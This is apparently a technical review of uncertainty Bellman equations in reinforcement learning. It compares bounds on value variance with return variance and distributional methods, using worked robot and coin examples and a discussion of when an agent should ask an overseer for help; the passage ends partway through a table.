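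According to Luis and colleagues, Markou and Rasmussen (2019) found in tabular exploration problems that the bound is loose in practice and that the resulting overestimates worsened regret. Overestimates could also make an agent that stops on a high B stop unnecessarily. If B is a true upper bound, a threshold on B will catch every state whose real variance is above the threshold, but it may also stop the agent in many states where the variance is low.

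### A tighter local term

Zhou and colleagues replaced ν with a local term that uses the values of the next states:

w(s, a) = Var[ μ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V̄(s′) ]

V̄(s′) is the mean value of the next state under the posterior. It is a fixed number, so the variance comes only from the unknown reward and transition probabilities at the current step. Under the independence assumptions, the agent can find V̄ by solving the ordinary Bellman equation in the mean model. The recursion itself stays the same:

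W(s, a) = w(s, a) + γ² E[ W(s′, a′) ]

For a Dirichlet posterior and a known reward, w is γ² times the variance of V̄(s′) under the mean model, divided by α_0 + 1. In the corridor, the next state has a mean value of 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The variance of these values is 4 and α_0 is 10, so w = 0.81 × 4/11 = 0.29. The factor 1/(α_0 + 1) measures unfamiliarity and shrinks roughly as 1/n after n visits. The variance in value across the possible next states converts it into units of value. When all the next states have the same mean value, w is 0 however few visits the agent has made.

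The proof uses the law of total variance, which splits the variance of Q(s, a) exactly into two parts. The first, w, is the variance due to the current step when later values are held at their means. The second is the average variance that remains because later values are uncertain. The proof needs Jensen's inequality only for the second part and doesn't need Qmax. In the corridor, the true value of the second part is 0.81 × E[p²] × 5 = 2.65. The recursion replaces E[p²], about 0.65, with the mean of p, 0.8, and gets 3.24. Adding w gives W = 3.53.

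| Quantity for the corridor | Local term | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | – | 2.95 | 1.72 |
| W | 0.29 | 3.53 | 1.88 |
| B with Qmax = 10 | 7.36 | 10.60 | 3.26 |
| B from visit counts, Qmax = 10 | 20.25 | 23.49 | 4.85 |
| B with Qmax = H × Rmax = 30 | 66.27 | 69.51 | 8.34 |

A robot that asks for help when the standard deviation exceeds 2 would continue if it used the true variance or W, but stop if it used any version of B. The door accounts for 92% of the total with W, close to the true share of 88%.

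Zhou and colleagues proved that W is never larger than B when all the independence conditions hold. Unlike B, W doesn't require the reward and the transition probabilities in the same state to be independent of each other, which is useful for tasks where, for example, the agent gets a reward only when a door opens and leads somewhere new. Because V̄ and the rewards are bounded, w stays bounded even with infinitely many states, whereas the sum in ν can grow with the number of next states.

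They compared the bounds on a chain of states with two equally likely models for each state. In the first model, every action ends the run with no reward. In the second, one of the two actions earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent along the chain, while the other ends the run. The policy picks between the actions at random. Both bounds were above the true variance, but W was much closer to it, especially on long chains. For a chain with ten possible rewards, solving the recursions gives a true variance of about 0.51 for the first rewarding action, compared with 0.59 for W and 134 for B with Qmax = H × Rmax. Most of B's excess comes from that choice of Qmax. No Q-value can exceed 2 under this policy, and setting Qmax to 2 lowers B to 5.7.

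In larger problems, Zhou and colleagues use an ensemble of models to represent the posterior. Each model predicts a reward and a next state, and the agent adds the discounted estimated value of that state to the reward. The local term w is the variance of these totals across the models. Totals of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 from five models, for instance, give a w of 0.4. The agent then works backwards along an imagined run, adding each local term to γ² times the uncertainty accumulated from later steps. Because the value estimate V̄ is learned, the local terms will be wrong at first, but Zhou and colleagues proved that repeated updates of the recursion still converge to W if the local terms converge to their correct values.

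This method estimates uncertainty in units of value without a tuned scale factor, so Zhou and colleagues could check its estimates against real errors. They used a simple task in which a point moves in two or three dimensions for 30 steps and loses reward according to its squared distance from the origin. They divided the error in each estimated Q-value by the predicted standard deviation. Once the value network had trained long enough, these ratios roughly followed a standard bell curve, so the predicted uncertainties were about the right size.

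The test was favourable, however, because the point's movement and the policy were both deterministic. Luis and colleagues later showed that W equals the true variance in that case but can exceed it when the environment or the policy involves chance.

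## How does uncertainty about a value differ from the spread of outcomes?

Two delivery robots are at the lift. The first knows from long experience that the door opens on 80% of runs. Each run returns 8.1 or 0, with a variance of 8.1² × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 10.5. The second has never tried the door and still has the two candidate models from earlier, so the variance of its value at the lift is also about 10.5. More data would reduce the second robot's uncertainty about the value, but not the spread of the first robot's returns.

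Mannor and colleagues (2004) call these two kinds of variance *internal* and *parametric*. Internal variance is the variance of the return, which one could measure by starting many runs from the same state of a known environment and recording the returns. Parametric variance corresponds to value uncertainty, and one could measure it by collecting many fresh sets of data and estimating the value from each. The two are easy to confuse because both obey Bellman equations with the same γ².

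### Sobel's equation

The equation for return variance goes back to Sobel (1982). Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove it in a form that looks very like a UBE. For a known environment, a fixed policy and rewards that involve no chance:

D(s) = γ² Var[ V(s′) ] + γ² E[ D(s′) ]

D(s) is the variance of the return from state s. Var and E are over the next state s′, drawn from the true transition probabilities.

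The proof splits the luck in a run into two parts. The agent may land in a better or worse state than average, and it may then do better or worse than average from there. If Z is the return, then

Z(s) − V(s) = [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ] + γ[ Z(s′) − V(s′) ]

The second bracket averages to zero for every s′, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. This argument doesn't use Jensen's inequality or assume that states are never revisited, so the equation is exact even in tasks with loops.

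According to *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018), Sobel's own recursion was for the second moment, the average squared return. Subtracting V² from it gives the variance. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) extends this approach because the equations for the mean and the second moment are both linear, and so easier to approximate in large problems.

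Sherstan and colleagues returned to using the variance itself and allowed for random rewards. Their local term is the average squared temporal-difference error, where the error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). At the familiar door, V is 8, so δ is 2 on 80% of runs and −8 on the rest, which gives D(door) = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16. The earlier steps involve no chance, so each step back from the door multiplies D by γ² = 0.81, giving 12.96 in the corridor and 10.5 at the lift.

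An agent can learn D with ordinary temporal-difference learning if it treats δ² as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. Sherstan and colleagues compared this direct method with the second-moment method on a chain of four states with random rewards. When the agent learned the value estimate ten times as fast as the variance estimates, the second-moment method at first produced variances well below zero, while the direct method's estimate rose smoothly to the correct variance.

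### The same recursion with a different local term

The tighter UBE from the previous section is W(s) = w(s) + γ² E[ W(s′) ]. The table compares it with Sobel's equation.

| | Sobel's equation (D) | UBE (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | Variance of the return in one known environment | Upper bound on the variance of the value across possible environments |
| Local term | Variance of the next state's value when chance picks the next state | Variance, across models, of the reward plus the average value of the next state |
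| Weight on later steps | γ² | γ² |
| Average over next states | True transition probabilities | Mean model |
| Effect of unlimited data | Stays at its true size | Falls to 0 |

Sobel's local term is the variance of the value over next states. The UBE's local term first averages the value over next states within each model, which removes the randomness of the transitions, and then takes the variance of those averages across models.

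In the corridor example, the UBE's local term w was 0.81 × 4/11, or 0.29, where 11 is α_0 + 1. Without the division by 11, it would be 3.24, which is Sobel's local term for the mean model. Another thousand trips with the same success rate would reduce w to about 0.003, but Sobel's term would still be 3.24 if the door's mean value stayed the same.

### A fair coin and an unknown coin

Suppose an agent flips a coin it knows to be fair and receives 100 for heads and 0 for tails. The value is 50. Every return is 50 above or below that, so the return variance is 50² = 2,500. Only one model is possible, so value uncertainty is zero.

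Now suppose the agent doesn't know the coin's bias and starts with a count of 1 for each side. The table shows what happens if half of the flips come up heads.

| Flips seen | Variance of the value | Expected variance of the return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 833 | 1,667 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 192 | 2,308 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 24 | 2,476 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 2,497.5 | 2,500 |

Value uncertainty shrinks towards zero, while the expected return variance rises. It rises because the agent initially considers heavily biased coins quite plausible, and their flips vary less than a fair coin's. If the coin had instead landed heads a thousand times in a row, the variance of the value would be about 0.01 and the expected return variance about 10. The estimate of return variance moves towards the true variance, whether that is large or small, while value uncertainty shrinks towards zero in both cases.

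The sum in the last column is the variance of the next payout, given what the agent knows. An agent that tracked only this total could not distinguish a coin it had never flipped from one it had flipped a thousand times. The exact version of the UBE has to separate the two parts.

### What distributional reinforcement learning learns

*Distributional reinforcement learning* trains an agent to predict the whole probability distribution of the return instead of only its mean. Its modern form comes from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, who replaced the value in the Bellman equation with the random return itself:

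Z(s, a) = r + γ Z(s′, a′)

Here the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. To update its prediction, the agent takes the predicted distribution for the next state and action, multiplies its values by γ, adds the reward, and moves the current prediction towards the result. For the familiar door, this leads to a distribution with 80% of its probability on 10 and 20% on 0.

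Bellemare and colleagues proved that repeating the exact update for a fixed policy converges to the true return distribution. They stress that this distribution describes the randomness of the agent's interactions "rather than some measure of uncertainty about the environment itself". An agent that knew everything about the fair coin would still predict 0 or 100 with equal probability, so a wide distribution is not evidence of ignorance.

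An agent can also predict a narrow distribution because it has seen too little data. If it has flipped the coin once and won, it has seen only a return of 100, and a prediction fitted to that data has zero variance. With more flips, the predicted variance grows on average, even though the agent knows more about the coin. For a fair coin, the average variance among n observed flips is 2,500 × (1 − 1/n), which is 1,250 after two flips and 2,250 after ten.

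The spread is even harder to interpret while a neural network is still training. *ADDQ* (2025) treats the variance of a partly learned distribution as a mixture of real randomness and an error that shrinks as the number of samples grows. According to *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), the variance eventually settles close to the aleatoric part, but distributional learning alone offers no natural way to separate the two parts. *Value Flows* (2025), which learns return distributions with a newer kind of generative model, lists the same problem as a limitation.

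The predicted spread may also correspond to nothing in the environment. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, trained 33 agents on three simplified Atari games and looked for states where the network predicted that the two best actions carried different risks. For each action, Prasad restarted the game from saved copies of the state 2,000 times and compared the actual returns with the prediction. Among the strongest predictions, 40% to 95% gave a larger difference than the returns supported, depending on the game and algorithm. In some states of Breakout, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 runs returned the same amount, but the network still predicted a wide spread.

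The same test gave the opposite result in a purpose-built corridor, where the agent chose at each step between a sure reward and a fair-coin gamble of visible size. Here the test confirmed 97% of the predicted differences, so these networks can learn about risk when it is large and easy to see. Prasad found no signal that would let a user distinguish the two situations. The audit mostly concerns differences between two actions, so its percentages don't measure the error in one action's overall spread, and a simple alarm would use that spread.

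### Estimating both kinds of uncertainty

A common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several return distributions and compare them. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of electricity networks, defines an index for each kind. The aleatoric index is the average variance within the predicted distributions. The epistemic index is the average squared distance between those distributions and a central one. This distance reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

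Suppose two networks each predict outcomes of 0 and 100 with equal probability. The aleatoric index is then 2,500 and the epistemic index is 0. If instead one network predicts 0 with certainty and the other predicts 100 with certainty, the aleatoric index is 0 and the epistemic index is 2,500. Pooling the two predictions gives the same distribution in both cases, with equal probability on 0 and 100.

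The epistemic index is not quite the same as value uncertainty. If one network predicts a fair flip and the other a certain 50, both predictions have a value of 50, but the index is 625 because the predicted risks differ.

Some methods estimate both parts and then merge them. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (Sharma and Precup, 2026) uses an ensemble to predict the next state, and adds the average variance within the models to the disagreement between them. This total is enough for averaging the value over possible next states, which is the method's purpose. It would be a poor basis for an alarm, for the same reason as the total in the coin table.

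Other methods handle each kind of uncertainty in its own layer. In *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025), an inner measure scores a policy's random outcomes within one environment, and an outer measure sets how cautious to be about not knowing which environment is real. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses two layers and updates the posterior as data arrive. As the posterior narrows, the outer layer has less effect, but the aversion to random outcomes within the environment remains. These methods choose policies and don't decide when to stop, but they show that a designer can set the two kinds of caution separately.

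### Which one should make an agent ask for help?

Suppose the first robot, which knows that the door opens on 80% of runs, asks for help whenever its return variance exceeds 5. It will ask every day from the lift, because the variance there is 10.5 and more experience won't lower it. The helper usually can't lower it either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rule that an agent should pass a decision to an expert when the agent's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. An expert can't predict a fair coin toss better than the agent can, so the agent should not pass on that decision if asking has any cost.

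An alarm based on return variance can also fail to go off when help would be useful. Suppose a door in a new building is either always locked or never locked, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. Starting from the lift, the return is certain to be 0 if the door is locked and 8.1 if it is not, so the return variance is zero under both models. The variance of the value across the two models is 16.4, and one phone call to the caretaker would remove it.

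The result depends on how the robot calculates return variance. Luis and colleagues point out that a mean model involves chance even if every model in the posterior is deterministic. In this example, the door opens half the time in the mean model, and Sobel's equation gives a return variance of 16.4 at the lift. The alarm would then sound, but a door that really did open at random on half of all runs would give the same variance and also set it off.

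There is still good reason to tell an overseer about return variance. Suppose the robot's route includes a ramp where it has a well-established 1% chance of tipping over and causing 1,000 in damage. The expected loss is only 10 and there is no value uncertainty, but the return variance from this risk alone is 9,900. For the mail-order company that Mannor and colleagues studied, internal variance hardly mattered because it averaged out over very many customers. A small clinic that couldn't absorb the loss from a single accident can't rely on that averaging, and may want to decide for itself whether the robot should use the ramp. Variance alone is a crude measure for this purpose, though, because a 1% chance of gaining 1,000 would give the same figure.

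A second argument is that what looks like chance to one agent may be known to another. A self-driving vehicle can't predict the movements of a car hidden behind a building, but someone who can see the side road can. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* similarly argues that when instructions are ambiguous, an agent can't find out what the user meant by looking up more information, but it can by asking the user.

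*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses both signals. During training in a driving simulator, the agent requests advice from an expert controller when either signal crosses its threshold. The epistemic signal is the disagreement between several predicted return distributions, averaged over all actions. The aleatoric signal is the variance among the lowest predicted returns for the action the agent intends to take, so the possibility of unusually high returns doesn't trigger a request. An unfamiliar road layout should raise the epistemic signal, while a junction with a blocked view should raise the aleatoric signal however often the agent has driven through it.

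The agent succeeded 5–7% more often than a baseline with the same type of return-distribution network. That gain reflects the whole system, including rules on how long advice lasts, so it doesn't show how much the separate signals contributed. Each threshold is a percentile of the signal's own recent values. With a 90th-percentile threshold and a signal that stayed in a steady range, the signal would exceed the threshold on about one step in ten, even on roads the agent knew well. That may suit a training scheme with a fixed budget for advice, but an overseer who wants calls for advice to become rarer as the agent learns would need an absolute threshold for value uncertainty.

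Separating the signals also lets the overseer respond differently to each. When the value is uncertain, the overseer can seek information, such as by having the door tested or calling the caretaker, and the robot should stop asking once it has the answer. When the odds are already known, the overseer needs to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The clinic could approve or forbid the ramp once, and the robot would have no reason to ask again unless the odds or the stakes changed.

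## What must be subtracted to get the exact variance of a value?

For the corridor, Zhou and colleagues' bound W on the variance is 3.53, but the true variance is 2.95. The excess comes from chance in the environment. Luis and colleagues worked out how much to subtract from each local term so that the recursion gives the true variance.

Suppose a signal sends the robot left or right at a fork in the corridor with equal probability. The robot knows these odds but not the exact value of either route. Each route's value has a variance of 4, the two uncertainties are independent, and there is no discounting. The value of the fork is the average of the two routes' values, so its variance is ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 4 = 2. Independent errors partly cancel, as they did on the chain of rewards. The recursion for W instead averages the two variances, which gives 4.

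### The exact equation

The exact version keeps the same recursion and changes only the local term:

U(s) = u(s) + γ² E[ U(s′) ]

u(s) = γ² ( Var_p̄[ V̄(s′) ] − E_models[ Var_p[ V(s′) ] ] )

As before, V̄(s′) is the posterior mean value of the next state. Var_p̄ is the variance over next states drawn from the mean model. Var_p is the variance over next states drawn from a single model in the posterior, using that model's own values, and E_models averages it over the posterior. Luis and colleagues write the factor γ² outside their local terms, but here u includes it, as w did earlier.

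As with W, the proof assumes independent states and no repeat visits. If the mean reward is also unknown, its posterior variance adds to u, as long as the reward is independent of the transition probabilities at the same state.

The derivation starts with Y, the average value of the next state in one model. In the corridor, Y is p × 10q. The corridor's value is γY, so its variance is γ²Var[Y], where Var[Y] = E[Y²] − E[Y]².

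1. *Rewrite E[Y²].* Within any one model, the square of an average equals the average of the squares minus the variance. Independence then allows the mean model to supply the weights for the average of the squares. In the corridor, the door's value has a mean square of 30 and the average variance within models is 4.36, so E[Y²] = 0.8 × 30 − 4.36 = 19.64.

2. *Rewrite E[Y]².* The same identity applies to the mean values under the mean model. The door's mean value is 5 and the variance over next states is 4, so E[Y]² = 0.8 × 25 − 4 = 16.

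3. *Subtract.* The squares leave 0.8 × (30 − 25) = 4, which is the expected variance of the next state's value. The variances leave 4 − 4.36 = −0.36, which is the local term before discounting.

Multiplying both parts by 0.81 gives 3.24 − 0.29 = 2.95, the true variance. Every step is an equality, so the result is exact.

### The gap between w and u

Luis and colleagues also proved that the exact local term is Zhou's term minus a gap:

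u(s) = w(s) − g(s)

g(s) = γ² E_models[ Var_p[ V(s′) − V̄(s′) ] ]

If this model is the true one, V(s′) − V̄(s′) is the agent's error in valuing the next state. So g measures how much that error varies across the states the agent might reach by chance.

The law of total variance explains why. It splits the variance of V̄(s′) under the mean model, which is the first part of u, into an epistemic part, w/γ², and the average variance of V̄(s′) within models. u then subtracts the average variance of V(s′) within models. Apart from w, this leaves only the extra variance that appears when each model's own values replace the mean values, and it enters with a minus sign. The errors, meaning the differences between each model's values and the mean values, average to zero over the posterior and are independent of the current transition probabilities, so their covariance with V̄ is zero on average. The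 extra variance is therefore just the variance of the errors, which can't be negative. So u is never larger than w, and U is never larger than W.

In the corridor, the error is 10q − 5 if the robot reaches the door and 0 if a trolley blocks the way. The gap is 0.81 × E[p(1 − p)] × 5 = 0.81 × 0.145 × 5 = 0.59, which accounts for all of the excess in W. At the fork, g is 2, and w is 0 because the robot knows the odds.

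According to Luis and colleagues, the gap vanishes only if there is no epistemic uncertainty left, or if the environment and the policy are both deterministic. In the second case, each model allows only one next state, so the error can't vary across next states. A policy that picks actions at random can create a gap even in a deterministic environment.

Those conditions are slightly too strict. The gap is zero whenever the error is the same at every next state that a model allows. This is true at the untried door, because the robot knows what success and failure are worth, just not their odds. It is also true at a fork with two equally long branches that lead to the same untried door. If the robot has overestimated one branch, it has overestimated the other by the same amount, so the errors don't cancel.

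### A difference between two return variances

The exact variance can be described more simply using the return variance D from Sobel's equation. Suppose we draw one model from the posterior and run the robot once in it. By the law of total variance, the variance of the return is the average return variance within models plus U, the variance of the value across models.

The total is also the return variance in the mean model. The probability of a complete run is a product of transition probabilities. Since no state repeats and different states are independent, the average of that product over the posterior equals the product of the averages. Therefore

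U(s) = D_p̄(s) − E_models[ D_p(s) ]

From the corridor, the mean model gives a return of 9 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its return variance is 19.44. The average return variance across models is 16.49, so the difference is again 2.95. The earlier coin table shows the one-step case of this formula.

The formula also distinguishes between the two doors, which an alarm based on the mean model did not. The first term is 16.4 for both. For the door that is either always or never locked, the second term is 0, so U is 16.4. For the door that opens at random, the second term is 16.4, so U is 0.

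### The published example by hand

Luis and colleagues illustrate the equations with a short chain of states. Their results match the following set-up. From the start state s0, the agent reaches s2 with probability δ, and from s2 it reaches a payoff of 100 with probability β. If either step fails, it gets nothing. There is no discounting. δ is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.6, and β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.4.

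The four possible models give s0 a value of 35, 30, 28 or 24. The mean is 29.25, and a correct recursion must return the variance, 15.69.

| State | w | g | u | W | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 5.06 | 5.63 | −0.56 | 21.31 | 15.69 |
| s2 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At s2, the variance of 100β is 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25. The gap is 0 because the values of the next states are certain.

At s0, the mean value of s2 is 45, so w is 45² × 0.0025 = 5.06. (The paper's table has 5.0.) The mean probability of reaching s2 is 0.65, so W is 5.06 + 0.65 × 25 = 21.31, about 36% too high. The gap is E[δ(1 − δ)] × 25 = 0.225 × 25 = 5.63. Subtracting it from w leaves a local term of −0.56, and adding 16.25 gives the correct variance of 15.69.

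The example also shows why the choice of formula matters when an agent estimates these quantities from samples. The return variance from s0 is 2,069.4 in the mean model and 2,053.8 on average within the four models. A 1% error in either figure would be larger than the answer, which is their difference of 15.6. The definition of u has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it subtracts 461.3 from 460.7. The form w − g is less sensitive to such errors because it subtracts only 5.63 from 5.06.

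Luis and colleagues compared three versions of the local term that are algebraically equal under the assumptions but differ slightly when the assumptions fail. The versions performed similarly in their exploration test, and their other experiments used w minus the variance of the errors by default.

### Why a local term can be negative

The term u can be negative because it is not a variance but a correction to the second part of the recursion, γ²E[U(s′)]. That part averages the variances of the next states, so it ignores any cancellation between their errors. If the cancellation outweighs the agent's uncertainty about the current step, u is negative. The variance U still cannot be negative as long as the assumptions hold.

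So u is not a novelty score, even though it replaces one in the recursion. At s0, the agent is unsure whether δ is 0.7 or 0.6, yet u is −0.56. At a state with one certain exit, the agent has nothing left to learn, and u is 0. An agent that ranked states by u would therefore treat the fully known state as less familiar than s0.

The local term also depends on what the agent knows about later states. In the corridor, u is −0.29. If the robot learned that the door opens exactly half the time, the gap would disappear and u would rise to +0.29, even though the robot had learned nothing about the corridor. If it instead made thousands more trips down the corridor without trying the door, and got through on 80% of them, u would fall towards −0.65. An alarm should therefore use the accumulated U, never u alone.

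### Clipping the local term

The assumptions rarely hold exactly in practice. A Dirichlet posterior over all possible next states gives some probability to returning to an earlier state, and what a neural network learns about one state affects its predictions for others. Combined with negative local terms, these violations can make the computed U negative, so it cannot be a variance.

Luis and colleagues therefore replace u with max(u_min, u), where u_min is a chosen floor. A floor of 0 guarantees that the result is never negative and lies between U and W. The clipped term is at least u, and it is at most w because w is at least 0 and at least u. All three recursions have the same non-negative weights, so their solutions are in the same order.

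At s0 in the published example, clipping gives 0 + 16.25 = 16.25, which is 3.6% above the true variance, while W is 36% above it. For the corridor, clipping gives 3.24, which is 10% too high instead of 20%.

Clipping does not improve the estimate at the fork. Because the robot knows the odds, w is 0 and u is −2, so raising u to 0 makes it equal to w and the result is still 4. The overestimate can grow over several steps. With three such forks in a row, leading to eight routes with independent values, the true variance at the start is 4/8 = 0.5, but both W and the clipped version give 4. An agent that clips at 0 may therefore still badly overestimate its uncertainty in a familiar environment with a lot of chance and many uncertain destinations.

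### What the exact equation costs

The exact equation still requires sampling. The gap depends on the values in each individual model, so the agent has to draw models from the posterior and solve them. With N sampled models, Luis and colleagues count N + 2 Bellman equations for the exact UBE, N + 1 for taking the variance of the sampled values directly, and two for W.

An agent that has already solved N models could therefore estimate U directly, without any recursion. In the tabular setting, the exact UBE is worth using only if it gives a better estimate from the same number of models. With five models, the direct estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% if the values are normally distributed. Luis and colleagues suggest that estimates of the local terms are less sensitive to the number of models because those terms are usually small. Their exploration results provide some evidence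 for this, since the exact UBE performed well with only two models, while the direct variance improved with more.

### Two exploration tests

Luis and colleagues tested the exact UBE in two grid worlds where an agent has to explore to find the main reward. After each episode, the agent updated its posterior and sampled five models. It then looked for the policy with the highest estimated value plus one estimated standard deviation. The researchers compared three sources for the standard deviation: the exact UBE, W, and the direct variance across the five models. All agents used a discount factor of 0.99.

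A fourth agent used posterior sampling, a strong baseline that draws one model at random and follows the best policy for that model. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out to prove that posterior sampling is minimax-optimal, meaning roughly that no other method can guarantee much lower regret in the worst case. The proof uses a Bellman identity for the variance of the next state's value, summed over an episode.

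The first test, DeepSea, is a grid with L rows and L columns. The agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Each step to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/L, and reaching the bottom right corner gives a reward of 1. A single step to the left puts that corner out of reach for the rest of the episode. On a grid with 20 rows, an agent moving at random would reach the corner in fewer than one in 500,000 episodes.

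Each agent played 1,000 episodes with five random seeds, on grids of 10 to 40 rows, according to the first author's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Luis Goncalves, 2025). To speed up learning, every agent counted each observed step L times. The agent with the exact UBE had the lowest total regret on every size of grid. It was also the quickest to reach the point where it had found the reward in 10% of its episodes so far. All three agents that used a standard deviation learned faster than posterior sampling.

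The gap between W and U vanishes when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. DeepSea is deterministic, but this wasn't built into the agents. Their Dirichlet posteriors included random models, which created a gap until the agents had enough data. For this test, Luis and colleagues set the floor for u at −0.05 instead of 0 because it improved performance. In theory, the clipped result still lies between U and W, but it isn't guaranteed to be positive.

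The second test has seven connected rooms of five by five cells, with 181 states. The agent starts in the middle room and has 40 steps per episode. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.95 and otherwise lands in a random neighbouring cell. The starting cell gives a reward of 0.01, the centre of the leftmost room gives 0.1, and the centre of the rightmost room gives 1. Once the agent reaches the largest reward, it stays there until the episode ends. Over 5,000 episodes and ten seeds, with the floor at 0, the agent with the exact UBE again had the lowest regret, well below that of posterior sampling.

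The agent can return to earlier cells in this grid, so the theory no longer guarantees that U is exact. The agent that estimated the variance directly had much higher regret than the two UBE agents, and Luis and colleagues attribute this to its larger variance estimates. But the direct method makes no assumption about repeated states, and its estimate converges to the true posterior variance with enough models. The UBE estimates may therefore have been too low and still have led to better exploration.

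The size of the bonus might also explain some of the result in DeepSea. When Luis and colleagues doubled and tripled the weight on the standard deviation, regret rose for every method, so a smaller estimate could have helped just by making the agent explore less. The exact UBE still did best overall at each weight. However, neither test compared the estimates with the true posterior variance.

These experiments also measured exploration, and in neither grid world did the agent have to decide whether to stop and ask for help based on a fixed threshold. The size of the estimate matters for that decision. In the published example, the true standard deviation at s0 is 3.96, while W gives 4.62. A threshold of 4.3 would stop the agent if it used W, but not if it used U or the clipped version, which gives 4.03.

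### Propagating whole distributions

An agent deciding whether to stop may need to know more about a plan's value than its mean and exact variance. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20, while another has a 90% chance of being worth 4 and a 10% chance of being worth 34. Both have a mean of 7 and a variance of 81, but only the first could turn out worse than doing nothing.

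Luis and Bottero (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach from the variance to the whole distribution of the value. If P is a model drawn at random from the posterior, and V(s′) is the next state's value in that same model, then for a known reward

V(s) = r + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

This resembles the distributional Bellman equation for the return, but it averages over next states within each model instead of picking one at random. Averaging removes luck and lets errors at different next states cancel, as they do at the fork. Luis and Bottero define a Bellman update that leaves the correct distribution of values unchanged. Their algorithm, Epistemic Quantile-Regression, represents the distribution by its quantiles, the levels that the value falls below with given probabilities. A robot with these estimates could stop when the 5% quantile is negative,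 a rule that would distinguish the two plans. Luis Goncalves reports that learning the whole distribution adds little computation.

Other methods do not need a model. Metelli, Likmeta and Restelli (2019) proposed Wasserstein Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over the Q-value of each state and action. Its temporal-difference update moves this distribution towards a target distribution by finding their *barycentre*, the distribution with the smallest weighted total Wasserstein distance to both. *Utilizing Maximum Mean Discrepancy Barycenter for Propagating the Uncertainty of Value Functions* (Roy and Das, 2024) replaced the Wasserstein distance with maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. This method matched or outperformed the original on small tasks, again judged by the reward the agents collected.

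One version of Roy and Das's method stores each distribution as an ordered list of numbers, or particles. At every step, each particle moves a fraction of the way towards the reward plus the discounted particle with the same rank at the next state. If the robot always gets from the corridor to an untried door, the corridor's particles settle at 0.9 times the door's and stay there however many more trips it makes. This avoids the false confidence that moment updating produced in Bayesian Q-learning.

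At the fork, however, the particle rule has the same fault as W. It averages the lowest particle on the left with the lowest on the right, and the highest with the highest, as if the robot were always wrong about both routes in the same direction. With a small learning rate and the two routes' distributions similar in shape, the variance at the fork settles near 4 instead of 2.

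## What goes wrong when states repeat or share what is learned?

The earlier guarantees for B, W and the exact variance U assume that the parameters of different state-action pairs are independent and that no run visits the same state twice. A robot that tries a door again after it fails to open revisits a state, and a neural network that uses the same weights for every state breaks the independence assumption. When either assumption fails, the uncertainty estimate can be too high or too low. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous for an agent that stops when its uncertainty is high, because the agent carries on without a warning.

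### Where the proofs use them

The probability of a complete run is a product of transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. If no state repeats, each transition probability in the product is a different unknown quantity. By parameter independence, the one for the current step is then independent of all the others. The value of the next state depends only on those others, so

Cov[ p(s′|s, a), V(s′) ] = 0

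The same holds for V(s′)². The proofs need both results to compute the mean values and the weights on later variances from the mean model.

The Markov property, which most reinforcement learning assumes, does not guarantee that an agent's ignorance about one step is independent of its ignorance about another. It means that the next state depends only on the current state and action once the model is known, so it describes chance rather than what the agent has yet to learn. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) nevertheless derives an uncertainty recursion for a learned state space by treating the "informational shocks" at different steps as independent, and gives the Markov structure of that space as the reason.

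### Does unrolling a loop help?

O'Donoghue et al. and Luis et al. both assume that no state is visited twice. They satisfy this by unrolling the task into a separate copy of each state for each time step, which is why Luis et al. call the assumption "non-restrictive".

Unrolling a task replaces repeat visits to a state with visits to separate copies of it. For a single known model, this leaves the values unchanged. But when the transition probabilities are unknown, the copies of a state share them, so unrolling breaks parameter independence.

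Suppose the machine that earns 1 per step has a probability X of continuing to run, and X is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the machine's value, 1/(1 − 0.9X), is 1.82 or 5.26. The mean is 3.54 and the true variance is 2.97.

If the loop is unrolled and the copies are treated as independent, the machine has a new X at every step, so a low value at one step can be followed by a high value at the next. These errors partly cancel, and the variance falls to 0.41. In reality, if X is 0.5 at the first step, it is 0.5 at every step, and the errors add up.

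An agent could also apply the equations directly to the loop. The mean model has X = 0.7 and a value of 1/(1 − 0.63) = 2.70. The variance of X is 0.04, so Zhou's local term and its solution are

w = 0.81 × 0.04 × 2.70² = 0.237

W = 0.237 / (1 − 0.81 × 0.7) = 0.55

The supposed upper bound is less than a fifth of the true variance. The exact equation does worse, giving a negative variance of −0.24, because its local term is 0.81 × (1.534 − 1.660) = −0.102.

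| Method | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True posterior variance | 2.97 | 1.72 |
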